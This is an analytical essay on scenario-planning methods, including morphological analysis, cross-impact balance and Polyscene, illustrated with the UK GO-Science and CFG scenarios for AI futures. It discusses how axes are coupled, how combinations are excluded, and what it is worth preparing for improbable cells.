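GO-Science published no correlations, but anyone can calculate them from these scores if they treat the steps between scores as equal. Across the five scenarios, the correlation is about −0.94 between openness and safety, −0.79 between capability and cooperation, and +0.22 between capability and openness.

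These figures describe five scenarios that people chose for variety, not estimates of how the world works. With so few, a single scenario can change the result. The experts linked high capability to controlled access, so the correlation between capability and openness should have been negative. It is positive because of "Unpredictable Advanced AI", a scenario that goes against their judgement. Without that scenario, the correlation would be about −0.10.

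The correlations are still useful for finding gaps in the set. Both open scenarios score 1 or 2 on safety, and all three controlled ones score 4 or 5. The set therefore has no scenario in which openness and safety coexist, and none in which a few companies keep tight control of unsafe systems. If a department uses these five scenarios to test a restriction on open-weight models, the restriction is likely to look good, because openness and danger always occur together in the set. Using five axes did not prevent this problem, and made it harder to see than it would have been on a two-by-two grid with two empty cells.

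The experts' judgements also influenced the final set less than one might expect. "AI Disappoints" combines the lowest capability with controlled access, although the experts paired low capability with open access. "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" combines the highest capability with a safety score of 4, although the experts paired high capability with less safety. Voting for variety seems to have favoured combinations that the experts considered possible but not typical. This is a strength of the method, because a team that rejects only the pairs it finds really implausible can believe that two axes are linked and still keep a scenario that goes against the link.

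GO-Science left out some futures for reasons unrelated to coherence. It excluded largely benign scenarios because it wanted to test policies against difficult conditions, and it assumed no new intervention by the UK government. Excluding futures for being too pleasant is almost the reverse of Ritchey's normative ground. The choice is sensible for a stress test, but the omission of a safe, open and cooperative future does not show that such a future is incoherent, and GO-Science says that better futures are plausible.

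The sixth axis in the 2026 update doubles the number of possible combinations to 64. The Government Office for Science acknowledges that the new scenarios generally assume higher capability will lead to higher adoption, because more reliable systems will have more uses and earn more trust. It adds that if very capable AI coexisted with low adoption, fewer people might lose their jobs than the level of capability would suggest. A labour ministry might want to prepare for that future, but would have to write the scenario itself.

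### Nine questions and four published rules

CFG, as the Centre for Future Generations calls itself for short, published more of its exclusions. It chose morphological analysis because the method can handle more than two axes, and cites Norwegian security planning as a precedent. After narrowing its list of factors, it treated nine of them as yes-or-no questions:

- whether AI agents can reliably do routine office tasks
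- whether AI has automated AI research
- whether guardrails prevent large-scale misuse
- whether anyone has found an alignment method that works for very capable systems
- whether the US lead over China is narrow
- whether one developer is clearly ahead
- whether powerful open-weight models exist
- whether the US and China are in an all-out strategic race
- whether a multilateral safety agreement is in force

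Nine yes-or-no questions have 512 possible sets of answers. CFG looked for problems in pairs and triplets of answers, and discarded combinations that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policymakers. It describes four exclusions:

| Combination excluded | Reason | Combinations it removes on its own |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment method, no automated AI research | Alignment matters less when systems are less capable | 128 |
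| A clear front-runner, a narrow US lead, no multilateral agreement | The first two cannot both be true without an agreement | 64 |
| Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse | Less relevant to policy | 128 |
| A US–China race, no automated AI research | Governments would not give AI such priority | 128 |

Under the front-runner rule, CFG accepts a front-runner alongside a narrow US lead if there is an agreement, and it accepts either of the two on its own without an agreement. The problem arises only when a front-runner and a narrow US lead are combined with no agreement, so a team that checked only pairs would have missed it.

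Applied strictly, the four rules leave 210 combinations, though CFG doesn't give this figure. The answers on automated research, alignment and the US–China race can combine in five ways instead of eight. Those on the front-runner, the US lead and the agreement can combine in seven ways instead of eight, and those on open weights and guardrails in three instead of four. No rule restricts the question about office agents, which has two answers. The total is therefore 5 × 7 × 3 × 2 = 210.

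CFG ended up with about ten scenarios, so most of the narrowing came after the published rules. Some may have come from exclusions that CFG did not describe. For example, excluding combinations that have automated AI research without reliable office agents would reduce the 210 combinations to 126. CFG would still have had to group those 126 into about ten scenarios.

As worded, CFG's open-weight rule excludes powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse. CFG left this combination out "not because it is unlikely" but to keep the set short and relevant to policymakers, a reason that none of Ritchey's three grounds covers. The rule's notation also contradicts its wording, because it excludes powerful open-weight models where guardrails fail, which is where misuse seems most likely. Either version leaves 210 combinations, but the two sets differ. The wording is probably what CFG meant,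 since one of its scenarios has AI-driven cyberattacks causing mayhem.

The front-runner rule has a similar error. Its explanation gives the narrow US lead as at least one year, but CFG defines it as less than one year. A lead of at least a year would be compatible with a clear front-runner, so the rule makes sense only if the lead is shorter than that. These errors may not have affected the final scenarios. But they are easy to make when a team turns judgements into ones and zeros, and anyone who programmed the rules as printed would get the wrong futures without any warning.

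AI has automated AI research in half of the original 512 combinations. Only 42 of the 210 combinations left after the four rules lack this automation, and the alignment rule leaves alignment solved in all 42. CFG surely doesn't believe that slow progress solves alignment. By its own reasoning, solved and unsolved alignment are redundant cases when AI research isn't automated, which is a reason to merge them. Deleting the unsolved case leaves one combination that represents both but is labelled "solved", which is wrong for one of them. A team can avoid this by marking alignment as "either" when it merges combinations.

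CFG started its grouping with scenarios it called "must-have". One was an escalating rivalry in which AI automates AI research, the US lead is narrow and there is no treaty. Twelve of the 210 combinations fit this description if the US–China race is under way. CFG merged the variants that had the same policy implications.

Later, feedback from experts led CFG to split the arms race into two scenarios, one ending in open conflict and one in which the world stays divided for a long time without a war. None of the nine questions distinguishes these endings, so listing combinations and excluding some could not have produced the split. Morphological analysis thoroughly covers the uncertainties a team has written down, but it doesn't help the team find ones it has left out. Consulting 20 outside experts helped CFG catch this omission.

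### Rating outcomes one at a time

The largest of the AI exercises had about 30,000 times as many combinations as CFG's. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) defines 14 dimensions of AI's future, including the speed of the transition to advanced AI, how widely it spreads, who develops it and how strong international governance is. Each dimension has three or four possible outcomes, for a total of 46 (the text gives 47). Choosing one outcome from each dimension gives 15,116,544 combinations.

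The researchers, from the US National Intelligence University, surveyed people who work on machine learning, AI safety, governance and emerging risks. They received 79 completed surveys on how likely each outcome was and 42 on how much impact it would have. Respondents thought advanced AI was more likely to be developed by several leading companies in parallel (0.66) than to be open to everyone (0.49) or confined to one laboratory or government programme (0.38). These scores are ratings and do not add up to one.

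Respondents rated each outcome on its own. When some objected that the dimensions depended on one another, Kilian and colleagues told them to ignore this because the dependence would be evaluated separately. The researchers then scored each pair of outcomes by averaging the two ratings. For example, human-level AI had a likelihood of 0.51 and a competitive transition had 0.55, so the pair got 0.53.

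Averaging the ratings of two outcomes cannot show whether they fit together. In the survey, strong international governance had a rating of 0.43, an AI arms race 0.67 and international cooperation 0.37. Strong governance therefore averages 0.55 with an arms race and 0.40 with cooperation, so the stranger combination ranks as more likely. If the ratings were probabilities, 0.55 would also be impossible, because the probability of both outcomes cannot exceed that of the less likely one, which is 0.43 here.

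Some of the correlations the researchers calculated were extreme, such as 0.993 between race dynamics and the type of developer. But these are correlations between ratings. People who expect one dimension to matter a great deal may also rate another highly, or may prefer the top of the scale, and neither would show whether the outcomes would occur together. A network analysis of the correlations put fast transitions and centralised development in one group, and slower transitions and dispersed development in another. This matches the common belief that speed and concentration go together, but the grouping could also arise because respondents gave both fast transitions and centralised development very high impact scores.

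The researchers removed redundant and inconsistent pairs, which left 1,120. That is more than the 981 in the table above, probably because the paper also defines three routes to superintelligence, which would bring the count to 1,119. They used an algorithm to group pairs with similar scores into four clusters, and built a scenario from each cluster. The scenarios range from "Balancing Act", where AI develops slowly and has little impact, to "Emergence", where a centralised project in Asia achieves a sudden leap during an arms race.

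Sorting by score groups outcomes because they are about equally alarming or likely. This may explain why "Emergence" takes place in Asia. Respondents thought the United States or Europe much more likely to develop advanced AI first, but gave development in Asia a higher impact. The four scenarios therefore lie roughly along one line from mild to severe, and 14 dimensions have produced less variety than a good pair of axes could. The study is a valuable catalogue of what could vary and a record of what experts expected in 2022. But its way of combining outcomes does not check whether each pair could exist in the same world, and morphological analysis depends on that judgement.

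### Choosing a varied set by computation

GO-Science used a vote to narrow 13 combinations to five, and CFG grouped its combinations through discussion. In both cases, people may have favoured the futures most familiar to them. A computer could make this step more systematic. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) tried this in *Polyscene* for wars and shipping disruptions.

An analyst using Polyscene describes the present and writes rules for the events that could change it, including what must be true before each event can happen. The analyst also picks the drivers, which are the outcomes that distinguish one future from another, and sets a maximum number of events, such as five. The program finds the outcomes reachable within that limit and returns one scenario for each. It doesn't rank the scenarios by likelihood, so it doesn't favor familiar ones.

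Abdelwahed and colleagues point out that morphological analysis describes an end state but not how the world gets there. In their example, a simplified version of the 1973 oil crisis, a united group of oil producers can impose an embargo, and a united group can later split. Each event is possible when it happens, but if the group splits during the embargo, a divided group is left enforcing a policy that requires unity. The analyst states once that an embargo requires a united group, and Polyscene checks this at every step. The same check can show that a coherent end state cannot be reached. For example, a binding treaty between the US and China by 2028 might be consistent with the rest of a scenario but need more negotiation than the time allows.

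The war study covered six countries, which make 15 pairs. Each pair could be at war or at peace, giving 32,768 possible outcomes. Starting from 1 January 2021 and allowing five events, Polyscene returned eight scenarios, in which five of the 15 pairs went to war. In reality, three of those five pairs were at war by the start of 2026, and no other pair went to war. Five pairs picked at random would include all three about 2 percent of the time. However, the researchers wrote the rules after the wars had started, so this is weaker evidence than a forecast would be. In the shipping study, the scenarios for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of ships from the Red Sea from December 2023, but missed the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024.

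A program can make scenarios differ only in the ways the analyst has defined as important. If openness and safety are not among the drivers, the program won't show that they always move together. The program also needs more information than a list of compatible pairs. To use Polyscene for AI, a team would have to specify which events could let a rival catch up, what would make a government take over a laboratory, and what has to happen before countries sign a treaty. Experts disagree about all of these, and two teams with different rules could get entirely different sets of futures from the same program.

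## The case for weighing all the couplings together

Removing combinations by pairs works only if the judgements about pairs are compatible with one another. Three of the judgements that GO-Science collected from its experts are not:

- High capability goes with controlled access.
- Controlled access goes with high global cooperation, because cooperation is difficult when nobody controls who can use the systems.
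- High capability goes with low global cooperation, because of the risk of an arms race.

Each is reasonable on its own. But the first two together suggest that a world with highly capable AI would have high cooperation, and the third suggests the opposite. If a team treats all three as strict rules that work in both directions, every possible combination breaks at least one:

| Capability | Access | Cooperation | Couplings broken |
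|---|---|---|---|
| High | Controlled | High | Capability–cooperation |
| High | Controlled | Low | Access–cooperation |
| High | Open | High | All three |
| High | Open | Low | Capability–access |
| Low | Controlled | High | Capability–access |
| Low | Controlled | Low | All three |
| Low | Open | High | Access–cooperation |
| Low | Open | Low | Capability–cooperation |

Strict removal would therefore leave no scenarios. The two-way reading goes slightly beyond what the experts stated, since GO-Science does not list open access with low cooperation or low capability with high cooperation. Enforcing the three judgements only in the direction given above would leave three combinations, all with low capability. The team would then have ruled out highly capable AI, though none of the judgements is about how likely it is.

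The three judgements cannot all hold without exception, but they can all be true as tendencies. Every combination breaks at least one of them, so on average they can hold at most two-thirds of the time. In the bell-shaped model used earlier, that limit corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 for each coupling. An expert can therefore believe in three moderate correlations without contradiction, but one who puts all three at 0.8 must be wrong about at least one.

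Supporters of a method called cross-impact balance conclude that a team should add up all the influences on an outcome before deciding whether it fits the scenario. A strong influence can then outweigh a weak one, and the team can keep a combination even if one of its pairs looks odd.

### How cross-impact balance works

Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle, a researcher at the University of Stuttgart, developed the method in 2001 and published a detailed description in 2006. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) sets out the algorithm and proves several facts about it.

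The team first lists its uncertainties, called descriptors, and the possible outcomes of each, called states. Experts then score how each outcome of one uncertainty directly affects each outcome of another, usually from −3 (strongly restricts) to +3 (strongly promotes), with 0 for no direct influence. The scores have a direction, so the effect of capability on cooperation can differ from the effect of cooperation on capability.

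To test a combination, the team takes one uncertainty at a time and adds up the scores that the other outcomes in the combination give to each of its possible outcomes. The combination is consistent if no uncertainty has an alternative with a higher total than the outcome chosen for it. Ties are allowed. If zⱼ is the outcome chosen for uncertainty j, and Cᵢⱼ(k, l) is the score that outcome k of uncertainty i gives to outcome l of uncertainty j, the rule is

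Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l) for every j and every alternative l.

Weimer-Jehle's example is a group of five people who influence one another's opinions. Each can agree with a statement, disagree or be indifferent, which makes 243 combinations, but only two are consistent. In one, everybody is indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree while Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Max's view has a score of 2 for pushing Tom towards agreeing, but Helen's has a score of 3 for pushing him towards disagreeing, so Tom disagrees. A team judging one pair at a time might have rejected this combination because Max influences Tom and the two hold opposite opinions. The method can also reveal couplings that nobody entered. Tom and Ray hold the same opinion in both consistent combinations, although neither influences the other directly.

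If every matching pair of outcomes in the triangle above scores +1 in each direction, the rule keeps six of the eight combinations and rejects the two that break all three couplings. If the team decides that the arms-race effect is twice as strong as the others and doubles the scores between capability and cooperation, four combinations remain, and every one with high capability has low cooperation. Weimer-Jehle proves that at least one combination is always consistent when every influence is mutual and equally strong in both directions, so a conflict like this one cannot rule out every combination.

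An older method handles conflicting influences with probabilities. Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer developed cross-impact analysis in 1966 and first applied it in a card game that Kaiser Aluminum gave away as a promotion. In 1968 Gordon and Hayward turned it into a computer program, as Gordon (1994) recounts in *Cross-Impact Method*. Each event had a starting probability, and coefficients from −10 to +10 described its effect on the others. The program took the events in random order, drew a random number to decide whether each happened, and adjusted the probabilities of the others accordingly. It repeated this many times, and the share of runs in which an event happened became its new probability.

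In that program, one influence can raise a probability while another lowers it, so conflicting couplings cause no difficulty. But the experts have to supply probabilities, which may be inconsistent. If they think one event has a 50 percent chance and another 60 percent, Gordon shows that the chance of the first given the second must lie between 17 and 83 percent. Cross-impact balance doesn't require experts to supply probabilities, which makes their task easier, but it doesn't produce any either.

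### Four uncertainties from the GO-Science scenarios

GO-Science did not score its experts' judgements, so the matrix below is a new calculation that shows how the method would treat them. It covers capability, access, safety and cooperation, and leaves out level of use for now. If GO-Science's entry for one outcome lists a second outcome as coherent with it, the score from the first to the second is +1. All other scores are 0.

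| From (row) to (column) | High capability | Low capability | Controlled access | Open access | More safe | Less safe | High cooperation | Low cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **High capability** | – | – | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| **Low capability** | – | – | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Controlled access** | +1 | 0 | – | – | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 |
| **Open access** | 0 | +1 | – | – | 0 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
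| **More safe** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | – | +1 | 0 |
| **Less safe** | +1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | – | – | 0 | 0 |
| **High cooperation** | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1 | 0 | – | – |
| **Low cooperation** | +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 | – | – |

Take the combination of high capability, open access, less safety and low cooperation, which matches GO-Science's scenario "Unpredictable Advanced AI". Adding up the four rows for these outcomes gives the following totals:

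- High capability gets 2 and low capability 1.
- Open access gets 1 and controlled access 1.
- Less safe gets 3 and more safe 0.
- Low cooperation gets 1 and high cooperation 0.

No alternative has a higher total, so the combination is consistent. It pairs high capability with open access, which goes against one of the experts' couplings, and a team that strictly enforced that coupling would have removed the combination. Weighing all the couplings together keeps it, because the link from less safety to open access offsets the link from high capability to controlled access.

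Five of the 16 combinations pass the test:

| Capability | Access | Safety | Cooperation | Where the totals tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Controlled | More safe | High | Safety |
| High | Controlled | Less safe | High | Safety, cooperation |
| High | Controlled | Less safe | Low | Access, cooperation |
| High | Open | Less safe | Low | Access |
| Low | Open | Less safe | High | Capability, cooperation |

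All five combinations depend on at least one tie, and Weimer-Jehle calls such combinations marginal. If the chosen outcome had to beat its alternatives outright, none of the 16 would remain.

Deleting a single score changes the result. Without the +1 from "less safe" to "open access", controlled access outscores open access by 1 to 0 in "Unpredictable Advanced AI", and that combination becomes inconsistent. The other four remain consistent. Whether a planner using this matrix would prepare for powerful, open and dangerous AI therefore depends on the one statement behind that score.

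### When the reason runs the other way

It is also doubtful that this statement describes an influence. The experts paired less safety with open access because they thought more accessible systems are easier to misuse and harder to monitor. That would explain why openness makes AI less safe, but not why unsafe AI would become more open.

Cross-impact balance needs a direction for each influence, but GO-Science describes these relationships as ways in which outcomes "could be correlated", and a correlation has no direction. For six of the 16 scores, the reason the experts gave describes an influence in the opposite direction to the one in the matrix. For example, the matrix has low cooperation promoting high capability, but the stated reason is that highly capable systems could drive an arms race.

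The matrix already contains all six of these links in the direction that the reasons support. Deleting the six backward scores therefore keeps every coupling and removes only the assumption that it works both ways. Five combinations are still consistent, but the combination of low capability, open access, less safety and low cooperation replaces "Unpredictable Advanced AI". High capability now always comes with controlled access, and low capability with open access, so a two-by-two matrix of capability and access would have only two consistent cells.

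Correcting the directions changes what a government would plan for, even though the experts' judgements stay the same. Under the original scores it would have reason to plan for powerful open models that nobody can recall, but under the corrected directions it would plan for openness only where AI is weak. A team using this method should therefore ask experts directly what each outcome would cause, instead of converting a list of things that seem to go together.

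The result also depends on which uncertainties are included. Adding GO-Science's fifth axis, level of use, to the original matrix in the same way gives 32 combinations, of which only three are consistent. One of them is "Unpredictable Advanced AI", with low use. Deleting the score from "less safe" to "open access" no longer makes it inconsistent, because the experts also paired low use with open access.

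Only one of the three passes without any ties. It has high capability, controlled access, more safety, high cooperation and high use. It is close to the kind of benign future that GO-Science left out of its scenarios. The experts' judgements support it better than any other combination, although the experts may have found it easy to think of good things that go together.

### What adding the scores assumes

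An expert who scores one influence +2 and another +1 means that the first is stronger, but she probably hasn't judged it to be exactly twice as strong. The scores are ordinal, so they rank influences without reliably showing how much stronger one is than another. The method still adds them as if two weak influences always equalled one moderate one.

Weimer-Jehle proves that multiplying all the scores that affect one uncertainty by the same positive number leaves the results unchanged. Experts on cooperation can therefore use a more generous scale than experts on safety without changing the results. The relative strength of the influences on the same uncertainty does matter.

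In the worked example, every statement counts equally because GO-Science did not publish how strong each influence is. If the push from high capability towards controlled access is slightly weaker than the push from less safety towards open access, "Unpredictable Advanced AI" passes without a tie, and the same future with controlled access fails. If the push from high capability is slightly stronger, the open version fails and the controlled one passes. Nobody asked the experts to compare these two influences, so the matrix gives no good reason to prefer either future.

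A team can test how much this matters by changing the scores at random and counting how often each combination stays consistent. Ross and Ross (2026), in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance*, do this for scenarios of Germany's energy transition. Small, independent random changes to every score in the four-uncertainty matrix would leave a combination with one tie consistent about half the time, and one with two ties about a quarter of the time. A planner who ran this test would see that none of the five is reliable. The test would not detect the backward arrows, because it varies the size of the influences around the scores entered by the experts or by the person coding their statements.

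Adding up the influences also assumes that each one has the same effect whatever the other outcomes are. Open access might make AI much less safe if the models are highly capable and hardly matter if they are weak. The matrix has only one score for the effect of open access on safety, so it cannot directly represent this difference. *Cross-Impact Balances (CIB) for Scenario Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2023) lists context-sensitive influences among the method's limitations. Analysts can work around this by adding an extra uncertainty for the combination, such as whether highly capable models are openly available. The 2009 paper proves that, with enough of these extra uncertainties, the method can represent any system with a finite number of outcomes, but each one makes the matrix larger and harder for experts to fill in.

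### Consistent does not mean probable

A consistent combination can still be unlikely. The method doesn't account for how likely each outcome is on its own, so a combination might pass the test even though it requires a breakthrough that experts give a one percent chance.

A combination that fails the consistency test can still happen. In the original four-uncertainty matrix, low capability with open access, less safety and low cooperation fails by one point, because less safety and low cooperation both push towards high capability. Yet a world full of weak, badly controlled systems and quarrelling governments is easy to imagine, and it would be dangerous. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) argues that methods without probabilities are a problem for risk assessment, because risk analysts usually want an estimate that may overstate the danger but doesn't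 understate it. Leaving out a harmful combination because it narrowly fails a consistency test would understate the danger.

Ross and Ross caution that consistency does not guarantee a fully coherent story. The scores can balance even if nobody can explain how such a world would come about, so a team still has to write the story and see whether it makes sense.

### Following a combination over time

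The consistency test describes a state in which nothing pushes any outcome to change. To follow feedback over time, the method needs a succession rule for turning an inconsistent combination into the next one. The usual rule changes every outcome that has a better-supported alternative, all at once, and repeats until nothing changes or the sequence loops. Other versions change only the outcome with the largest mismatch, or the one that reacts fastest.

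All of these rules stop at the same consistent combinations, but they can lead from the same starting point to different ones. In the original matrix, "AI Disrupts the Workforce" and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" both have high capability, controlled access, more safety and low cooperation. High capability and low cooperation both undermine safety there, and controlled access and good safety together outweigh the push towards an arms race. Safety and cooperation are therefore both due to change:

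| What changes | Where the sequence ends |
|---|---|
| Both at once | Less safe, high cooperation |
| The larger mismatch first (safety) | Less safe, low cooperation |
| Cooperation first, because it reacts faster | More safe, high cooperation |

Capability stays high and access stays controlled in all three. If governments reach an agreement before safety deteriorates, the agreement protects safety. If safety deteriorates first, safety can no longer help bring about an agreement. The scores are identical in both cases, so a team needs to know how quickly each factor can change as well as what influences it.

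Under the usual rule, and if tied outcomes stay as they are, seven of the 16 starting combinations lead to high capability, controlled access, less safety and low cooperation. No other consistent combination is reached from more than three. These counts don't show which future is most likely, because they give every starting point equal weight, including ones that look nothing like the present.

Some systems never settle into one state. Suppose high capability frightens governments into cooperating, and cooperation slows capability down. The fear fades, cooperation lapses, and capability picks up again. None of the four combinations of capability and cooperation is consistent, because each leads to the next. A planner who looks only for consistent combinations would find none, although the cycle would make a useful scenario.

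The succession rule also applies the same influences at every step. Ross and Ross add random shocks to their version but acknowledge that it still does not explicitly model a break in how the system works. Such a break could come when AI systems take over most AI research. Experts might judge today that high capability requires large firms with thousands of researchers, and score its link to controlled access accordingly. If a small group with enough computing power could then do the same work, that score would be wrong, and the team would need a second matrix for the world after the change.

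## The case for keeping improbable combinations

Analysts using morphological analysis or cross-impact balance judge a combination by what experts currently believe about how outcomes affect one another. If those beliefs are wrong, the tests may remove the futures that would surprise people most. Some scenario planners therefore keep combinations that seem not to fit together, because they think the main purpose of scenarios is to stretch people's thinking. Shell says its scenarios encourage leaders to consider events that "may only be remote possibilities".

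GO-Science wanted its 2023 scenarios to be plausible, which meant each needed a believable path from the present to 2030. It also wanted them to be stretching and sometimes uncomfortable. These aims conflict when the most surprising combination is also the one experts find hardest to believe.

### What the axes are for

Whether a team should keep an improbable combination depends partly on what it uses the axes for. In *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014) show that even planners from the same school interpret the matrix in significantly different ways. They contrast two interpretations, "grid" and "frames", and find that the method has advantages and drawbacks under each.

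How a team handles coupled axes depends on whether it treats them as a fixed grid or as provisional frames. In a fixed grid, every scenario has to match its coordinates, so a coupling is a defect that leaves the team with a cell it can't honestly fill. If the axes are provisional frames, each cell is a way of looking at the planner's situation, and the team can revise the axes as the stories develop. An odd cell then prompts the team to ask which assumption makes it seem odd. This fits *Strategic reframing as a multi-level process enabled with scenario research*, which describes reframing as building frames that depart from an institution's established ones. But a team that can always reinterpret a cell may never admit that it chose bad axes.

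Planners may not agree on which interpretation they are using. For *Practicing the Scenario-Axes Technique* (2006), van 't Klooster and van Asselt observed professional futurists at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research for two years. They found three uses of the axes side by side, which they called "backbone", "building scaffold" and "foundation", although in theory the axes bring people with different perspectives into one shared structure.

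Taken literally, these metaphors imply different things about a coupled pair of axes. A backbone runs through the finished scenarios, so a coupling weakens all of them. Builders take a scaffold down once the building stands, so a coupling matters only if it kept the team from finding a good story. A foundation stays in place, but the team can add other factors to make the four stories differ. Two colleagues who use different metaphors could therefore agree on how strongly the axes are coupled and still disagree about dropping a cell.

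### Trends that run against each other

Postma and Liebl (2005), in *How to improve scenario analysis as a strategic management tool?*, argue that the conventional method struggles when a trend and its countertrend occur together, or when nobody thought of a trend beforehand. They suggest this may be because the method requires causality and consistency. They propose treating "paradoxical trends" as drivers of the future, and discuss several kinds of scenario that could do so, including openly inconsistent ones.

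In 2023 the United States and China both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration on managing AI risks together. The same year, the United States announced limits on American investment in China's AI and advanced chip industries. A team that had listed "the two countries cooperate on AI" and "the two countries restrict each other's AI industries" as possible outcomes beforehand might have rejected the pair as inconsistent.

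Kosow (2015), in *New outlooks in traceability and consistency of integrated scenarios*, takes the more standard position that consistency is part of what makes something a scenario. The 2023 example doesn't refute this, because cooperating on safety while competing over industry is consistent once the team describes the two separately. Postma and Liebl's argument is therefore more convincing as a criticism of coarse axes than of consistency itself. But every workable set of axes is coarse, so teams will keep meeting consistent combinations that look paradoxical.

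Sondeijker's "transition scenarios" in *Imagining Sustainability* are meant to create a sense of urgency, change mindsets and inspire action in the short term, and do not aim to be plausible or realistic. That may suit a sustainability campaign, but an unrealistic scenario can't help much when a ministry is testing a regulation and needs to know how people and companies could really behave.

### How powerful AI could become open

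"Unpredictable Advanced AI" is a more useful kind of improbable scenario because it describes how AI could become highly capable without controlled access, even though GO-Science's experts linked the two.

The story begins with a conflict that disrupts the supply of advanced chips, so only the large laboratories can afford them. Open-source developers respond by building systems of interacting tools that need less computing power and training data. Several well-known developers leave the large laboratories to join them because they worry about a few companies holding so much power. In the late 2020s, one group combines several capable but narrow systems into agents that can plan and complete long tasks on their own. The large laboratories had not fully anticipated this design and need a few weeks to catch up.

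Each of the experts' reasons for the coupling fails at some point in this story:

| Why high capability should go with controlled access | What happens in the story |
|---|---|
| Large technology firms drive the progress | Open-source developers make the breakthrough |
| Capable systems need a lot of data and computing power | A combination of narrow systems needs less of both |
| Firms control who can use the systems | The developers release theirs to everyone |

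Concentration helps to cause its own reversal here. The chip shortage that leaves the large laboratories with most of the supply also pushes everyone else to find methods that need fewer chips, and the laboratories' power drives away some of their staff. None of these developments would look dramatic on its own. *Critical and strategic factors for scenario development and discontinuity tracing* uses the term "hidden discontinuity" for a break caused by several unspectacular trends combining.

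The story is also consistent with part of what the experts believed. GO-Science expected leading companies to catch up quickly with any open-source advance, and in the story they do. The open developers lose their lead within weeks, but malicious users still have the tools. The coupling between capability and control therefore breaks only briefly if "control" means who is ahead, but for much longer if it means who has access.

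A strict consistency check might have rejected the scenario because of how the axis is worded. The "open access" end includes an unconstrained supply of chips, but this very open future starts with a chip shortage. The story is coherent, but it doesn't fit the definition of the outcome it is meant to illustrate.

The laboratories' surprise is the least convincing part. By 2023, programs such as Auto-GPT were using a language model to split a goal into smaller tasks and work through them with tools from the internet, although they often got stuck in loops. This makes it more plausible that open developers would pursue the idea, but companies with far more staff and chips also seem less likely to overlook it.

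Members of the public found the scenario easier to accept. The 32 people in workshops for GO-Science generally thought it was largely plausible, and some felt it was already starting to happen. Their reaction shows that the story was easy to believe, but it is weak evidence of how likely the scenario was.

Keeping the scenario changed the policy questions. If powerful AI stays with a few large firms, a government can concentrate on regulating those firms. GO-Science concluded from this scenario that effective rules might have to cover any developer or user, and that policymakers should consider ways to track or shut down models after release.

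### What would have to happen for the coupling to break

A team can use the same approach on any coupling. It lists the reasons two outcomes should go together and asks what event would make each reason false. It then checks whether the rest of the combination could still occur if that event happened.

For capability and control, this produces at least two more routes to the same cell. In one, a security breach at the leading AI company makes its best models freely available. GO-Science describes this route separately, as a "wildcard" that it considers possible but unlikely by 2030. Large firms still drive progress and the models still need a lot of computing power to train, so only the third reason in the table fails. In another route, a large company deliberately publishes a frontier model. In 2023 Meta had the resources to compete with the leading laboratories and was releasing its models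 openly.

These routes call for different preparations, so a team that writes only "powerful and open" in the cell has too little to plan with. Better security at AI companies would make a leak less likely but would not prevent a deliberate release, and neither security nor a rule for large companies would stop a group of independent developers.

If nobody can think of an event that would break the coupling, that is weak evidence for leaving the cell out, because the events that matter most may be the ones nobody thinks of.

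There is also an arithmetic reason to look for such events. Suppose a team is 90 percent sure that capability and control have a correlation of 0.8, and gives a 10 percent chance that something removes the link entirely. One corner of the matrix has capability more than one standard deviation above the middle and control more than one below it. In the bell-shaped model used earlier, the chance of that combination is less than one in ten thousand if the link holds and about one in 40 if it is gone. The weighted average is about one in 400, and nearly all of it comes from the cases where the link fails. The team would therefore learn more from asking what could break the link than from estimating the correlation more precisely.

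### What an improbable cell is worth

Preparing for an improbable cell is worthwhile if the preparation costs less than the loss it prevents on average. Suppose a cell has a 5 percent chance of occurring and would cause a loss of 100, which a plan made in advance would halve. The plan saves 50 in one case out of 20, so it is worth up to 2.5. A planner who particularly wants to avoid disasters might pay more.

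A plan for a likely cell may be worth less than a plan for an unlikely one. With a correlation of 0.95 between the axes, each matching cell has a chance of about 45 percent and each mismatched cell about 5 percent. If a matching cell would cause a loss of 10 and a plan would halve that loss, the plan is worth about 2.25 (45 percent of 5), slightly less than the plan for the mismatched cell.

How much to spend on a plan for an improbable corner depends heavily on the corner's probability. If the plan would save 50, a chance of one in 400 justifies spending only about 0.13 on it. Since nobody can estimate such chances well, it often helps to work backwards from the cost. If the same plan costs 1, it is worth funding when the chance is above 2 percent, so the team has to judge only whether the chance is above or below that figure.

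Planners also don't have to pay for everything up front. Cornelius (2005), in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*, explains that scenarios can help companies identify options, decide when to use them and estimate their value. Suppose the full plan costs 10 but its benefit is only 2.5. The planner might instead pay 0.5 now to keep the plan ready and spend the 10 only if a warning sign appears. If the sign always comes before the bad outcome, and also appears in 10 percent of other futures, the average cost falls to about 1.95, so the plan is worthwhile.

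The warning has to come early enough to act on. In "Unpredictable Advanced AI", hostile actors follow the open-source work closely and use the new tools as soon as they are out, so a government that waits for the release would act too late. Earlier signs in the story include the chip shortage and the move to methods that need less computing power. GO-Science placed both in 2025, several years before the breakthrough.

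### Contradictions, scarce attention and equal space

Preparing for an impossible combination has no value, however large the imagined loss. Defenders of improbable combinations can accept this and still ask the team to check whether the two outcomes really contradict each other or only seem to because of how they are worded. The chip shortage in "Unpredictable Advanced AI" conflicts only with the wording, and the team can fix that by making chip supply a separate question. If the two outcomes still can't both be true after rewording, the team should drop the cell.

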